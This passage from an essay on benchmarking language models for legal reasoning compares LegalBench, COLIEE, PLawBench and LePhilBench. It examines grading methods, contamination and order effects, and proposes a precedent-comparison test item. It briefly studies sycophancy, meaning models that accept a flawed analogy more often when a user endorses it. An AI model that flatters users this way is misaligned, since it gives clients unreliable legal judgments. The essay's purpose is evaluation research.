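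Suppose a model accepts the comparison with precedent A 40% of the time when nobody endorses it and 60% of the time when the firm's owner does. The owner's endorsement accounts for 20 percentage points, and the other 40 come from comparing the cases poorly. Training the model to disagree with users might remove the 20 points, but it would still miss the bribe and the disclosures 40% of the time.

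## What current benchmarks measure and miss

People choosing a model for legal work are more likely to look at a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method, than to test how often the model accepts flawed analogies. None of the four benchmarks compared here requires a model to distinguish a precedent or to choose between two precedents that support opposite outcomes.

### What goes in and what counts as correct

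*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 short tasks, mostly on American law. In nearly three quarters of them, a model interprets a contract clause, a privacy policy or a similar text. Two tasks touch on precedent. In one, the model decides whether a sentence from a judgment overrules an earlier case. In the other, it picks the statement of a court's holding that best answers a legal question. In the tasks on applying law, the model applies a rule or a named legal test, for example to decide whether selling a bicycle counts as a sale of goods, so it doesn't have to compare the facts with those of a decided case. Guha and colleagues kept to questions with one correct answer and warn that the benchmark doesn't suit tasks where "reasonable minds may differ".

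COLIEE is an annual competition for research teams. Satoh's *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation* (2026) lists two tasks on Canadian case law, two on Japanese statutes and two pilot tasks on Japanese tort claims. In case retrieval, a system receives a judgment with its citations removed and must find the cases the court cited. In case entailment, it receives a fragment of a decision and must find the paragraphs of an earlier case that support it. Both tasks reward finding a helpful precedent, but neither answer key records why a court rejected an unhelpful one. The pilot tasks come closer to testing rival arguments because a system must predict which of the two sides' claims the court accepted, but those claims are not rival precedents.

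*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 questions based on Chinese legal practice. A model questions a confused client, analyses a dispute or drafts a court document, and is scored on each item in an expert's rubric. The rubrics for analysing disputes have headings for the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes, but not for precedent.

The fourth benchmark, LePhilBench, pairs US Supreme Court opinions with dissents. Zheng, Lee and colleagues built it for *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) to test whether models can follow a judge's general outlook on law.

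| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | A short text or set of facts, and a question | The single recorded answer | 88.6% (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| COLIEE, case retrieval | A judgment without its citations, and a collection of cases | The cases the court cited | F1 of 0.42 (2026 winner) |
| COLIEE, case entailment | A fragment of a decision, and an earlier case | The paragraphs that support it | F1 of 0.49 (2026 winner) |
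| PLawBench | A client's story or a dispute | The points on an expert's rubric | 69.7% (GPT-5.2, January 2026) |
| LePhilBench, prediction | Facts, a legal question and a judge's profile | That judge's answer | 71.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash, October 2026) |

(F1 combines precision, the share of a system's choices that are right, with recall, the share of right answers it finds. A perfect score is 1.)

On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, which covered 151 models in October 2026, GPT-5 scored 86.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 83.1%. On the accident case in Kansas and Nebraska, GPT-5 followed the governing law 100% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 50% of the time. Two models that score within three points of each other on a broad benchmark can therefore differ greatly on one component of the skill.

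The order of the top models on PLawBench also depends on how the task types are weighted. Shi and colleagues weight the three types 2:5:3 and say this reflects the number of questions in each, but 750 of the 850 questions are case analyses. If we weight the published scores by the actual question counts, Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.2, by 67.8% to 67.4%.

Systems can also do well at retrieval for reasons that have little to do with law. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which begins by discarding every case later than the judgment in question, as a lawyer would. But it also discards any case used as a query elsewhere in the competition, because those cases are rarely correct answers. That step exploits how the dataset was put together and would not help with real legal research.

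### Opinions paired with dissents

Zheng and colleagues collected 489 cases from December 2005 to June 2025, each with exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent. The two opinions start from the same facts, statutes and precedents, and give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. For 110 of the cases, three law-trained annotators classified both opinions on 14 scales, such as whether the author interprets laws by their text or by their purpose.

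In one task, the model classifies the opinions in the same way. The annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the labels, and the leading models agreed with them about as often. In the other task, the model receives the facts, the question and a profile of an unnamed justice, and predicts the justice's answer. The profile is built from that justice's earlier opinions. Each case counts twice, once for the author of the Court's opinion and once for the dissenter, so a model that ignores the profile scores exactly 50%, even if it remembers who won every case. Few other tests built on famous judgments have this protection against remembered outcomes.

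The protection was badly needed. Without a profile, the ten models gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues put down to recall. The split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme disguised with new names support this reading, since models matched the real court on only about half of them. (Those models were older and the courts were different, so the comparison is rough.)

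With a profile, accuracy on the dissenters rose from 9.1% to 40.6%, and accuracy on the justices who wrote the Court's opinions fell from 90.9% to 82.9%. The overall average was 61.7%. Zheng and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models can apply a legal philosophy, because the justice's name was hidden. But the profile's 14 numbers may be enough to identify a justice, or at least a political camp, and a model may remember how that camp voted. Removing the scale for conservative and liberal views still left an improvement of 10.1 points, but other scales, such as the one for originalism, probably carry some of the same information.

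One of the 14 scales measures whether the justice tends to follow precedent or revise it. When the researchers supplied one scale at a time, this was the only one that didn't improve predictions. The prompts also contained no precedents, so the models had none to follow or distinguish.

The pairs could support a more direct test. A researcher could find precedents that one opinion follows and the other distinguishes, and have a model explain the difference each side relies on. The two opinions would give an expert answer for each side, and nobody would have to decide which was right. The researcher would need to disguise the facts first, because the opinions are probably in the models' training data.

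### Four ways of marking an answer

| Source of the mark | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computed rules | Whether the model applied the stated rules | The rules may not match how lawyers argue |
| Court outcomes | Whether the model reached the court's result | A sound argument for the losing side counts as an error |
| Expert rubrics | Whether the answer contains the points experts require | A good point that no expert listed earns nothing |
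| Model graders | How another model rates the answer, at low cost | The grader may favour the habits of models like itself |

Researchers often combine the last two by giving a model the experts' rubric, which can change the score greatly. Shi and colleagues show two gradings of one answer, about a couple who divorced on paper and later disputed some lottery winnings. Without a rubric, the answer scored 76.5 out of 80. With one, it scored 49, mainly because it left out required facts and statutes.

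A rubric can also be too narrow. PLawBench gives credit for reasoning only if the steps come in the correct logical order, so a lawyer who took another sound route might lose marks. The danger is greater with rival analogies, because if the expert who wrote the rubric would follow precedent A, a careful argument for following precedent B could lose most of the points.

### Predicting the court and reasoning well

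Court outcomes are the easiest answer key to obtain, because courts have already produced them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well matching a court's outcome indicates sound legal reasoning. They collected 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation.

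One prompt gave little guidance, another set out an expert's four-step method, and a third had the model work out a method from the Court's official guide. Three law students and three models then compared the assessments with the Court's own reasoning and rated how thorough each step was, from 1 to 5. The table covers the 22 cases the students rated.

| Prompt | Matched the Court's result | Thoroughness, rated by students | Thoroughness, rated by models |
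|---|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 82% | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert's method | 77% | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Court's guide | 77% | 4.22 | 4.00 |

The Court had found a violation in 77% of these cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 with either of the better prompts. The most accurate result beat that by one case and had the weakest reasoning. Accuracy on this set therefore provides no evidence of legal skill.

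In one case, Turkish prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction partly because printouts differ from published books, in that outsiders can hide messages in them and staff can't check large numbers of pages. GPT-5.4 missed that difference even with the better prompts, though a lawyer would use it to distinguish a precedent about books.

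Raina and colleagues also report that thoroughness and correct prediction were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. This is weaker evidence, because 60 rated assessments of only 22 cases are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.3. In addition, the students rated each assessment against the Court's reasoning, so a good argument that a dissenting judge might write would have scored poorly.

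The study's warning about model graders needs a similar qualification, because the students' average rating is itself a noisy standard. The three model graders agreed with each other more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but can't replace human graders. But if agreement between individual students is 0.09, the reliability of an average of three is only 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23, by the standard formula. Even a perfect grader would be expected to correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5, the best model grader, reached 0.33, about two thirds of that.

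Other researchers found much closer agreement. For PLawBench, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings correlated with experts' scores at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the task. In *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three experts 87.4% of the time, while individual experts agreed with that majority 83.4% of the time. These graders had detailed rubrics, and the answers probably varied more in quality than those of a single strong model. Raina and colleagues' own graders also matched the students at least 96% of the time on the simplest question, whether a step was present at all. Model graders seem fairly dependable at checking for a listed point. There is much less reason to trust them to judge which of two competent arguments is better, as two law graduates barely agreed with each other on that question in the trials of AI advocates.

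### Three distinctions out of four

Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a mark only if it is completely right. Suppose a new case and a precedent have four distinctions between them:

| Answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four distinctions | 1 | 1 |
| Three of the four | 0 | 0.86 |
| All four, plus the colour of the firm's vans | 0 | 0.89 |
| None of the four | 0 | 0 |

There is a good argument for being as strict as the trade-secret test, because if an answer misses the bribe, the other three distinctions may not be enough to protect the client, and the incomplete answer can still look complete. But F1 gives the bribe no more weight than any other distinction, which is a flaw. Reporting both measures shows whether a model usually fails by a little or by a lot. In *Legal Research Bench*, Claude Opus 5 earned 90.6% of available points but fully satisfied the rubric on only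 55.3% of questions.

Low scores can also come from a bad instruction, which someone who sees only the ranking could mistake for poor legal reading. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes an entry in COLIEE's case entailment task that used a prompt telling models to choose one paragraph. In the development data, 80% of cases had only one right paragraph, but the test cases had 2.94 on average, so even a perfect choice every time would have produced an F1 of about 0.51. When the team let the models choose several paragraphs after the competition, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.338 to 0.549, above the winner's 0.490.

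### Famous cases, few legal systems and no lawyers' scores

A model can match a court by reproducing a judgment from its training data, a problem known as contamination. Raina and colleagues saw models do this in early experiments, especially with well-known cases, so they used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards. GPT-5.4's training data run to the end of August 2025, so they could still include about half of the judgments. Testing an older model would have reduced this risk but revealed less about current models. COLIEE's organisers admitted only models released before 15 July 2025 to the statute tasks. *Legal Research Bench* keeps its 208 test questions private, which stops models from learning the questions, but their training data may still include the cases the questions concern.

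Invented cases avoid the problem, and changing the names in real ones reduces it. Neither method broadens coverage. LegalBench is mostly American and leans heavily towards contracts, PLawBench is entirely Chinese, and Raina and colleagues studied a single article of one convention. Skill at arguing from precedent may not carry over between legal systems, because courts differ in how far earlier decisions bind them. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found little coverage of human rights and international law. In its pilot on the right to water, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored only about 50% to 57%, and their answers varied considerably between runs.

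Whether a score is good is also hard to judge, because the published rankings for LegalBench, COLIEE and PLawBench list AI systems but no lawyers. An F1 of 0.42 for recovering a judge's citations may be better than it sounds, since several precedents may support the same point but only those the judge cited count as correct. A good lawyer working from the same edited judgment might not do much better. LePhilBench reports agreement between annotators, which provides a human comparison for its classification task, but nobody measured how well lawyers predict the justices from the same profiles.

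### Faults that show without a reliable key

Testing is still useful despite these problems. If a model finds for the firm when precedent A comes first and for the rival when precedent B comes first, its judgment is unstable, regardless of which side should win.

We can put an upper limit on a model's accuracy without knowing the answers. Suppose each case has one right winner, and a model decides every case twice, with the order of the parties reversed the second time. Whenever the two verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong. If they differ in a fraction *f* of cases, the model's average accuracy over the two orders can't exceed 1 − *f*/2. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, reversing the parties changed GPT-5 nano's verdict 57.8% of the time, so it could have been right at most 71.1% of the time under any answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict 11.2% of the time, so its limit is 94.4%.

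If either party could properly win, neither verdict is an error and the limit doesn't apply, but the losing party could still fairly complain that the order of the papers decided the case. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model judges well, because the model can be wrong in the same way every time.

### A better test item

A test item based on the recipe dispute could test several of these skills together. The model would read the two precedents, written as short judgments in ordinary prose from the same court and with equal standing, and then the new dispute. It would name the winner, explain how it dealt with each precedent, and state whether either one compelled the result.

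The researcher would then change three things, one at a time and in combination:

| Change | First version | Second version | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The firm guarded its recipe | The firm took no care of it | Treats the first version as open, and finds for the rival in the second |
| Order | Precedent A comes first | Precedent B comes first | Gives the same verdict |
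| Source of the comparison with A | Nobody endorses it | The firm's owner endorses it | Gives the same verdict |

The altered fact matters because of precedent B, in which a firm lost after taking no care of its secret and showing it to outsiders. Once the new firm has also been careless, the court has no grounds to distinguish B and must follow it. A model that still finds for the firm is wrong, whatever one's view of trade secrets. If it makes that mistake more often when the owner endorses the comparison with A, the difference measures sycophancy.

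In the first version, an answer can earn full marks for either verdict if it distinguishes the precedent on the other side. It loses marks if it misreports a precedent or treats one as compelling the result. Two lawyers should mark the reasons separately, and if they disagree about whether a reason is good enough, the researcher should record the answer as disputed rather than wrong.

The three changes produce eight prompts, and running each 20 times would give 160 replies. That is enough to reveal a large order effect on one dispute, but a general claim would need many disputes. The altered fact should favour the firm in half of them; otherwise, a model that always found for the rival would get every compelled verdict right. Lawyers should answer the same items, but each lawyer should see only one version of a dispute so that they can't repeat an earlier verdict.
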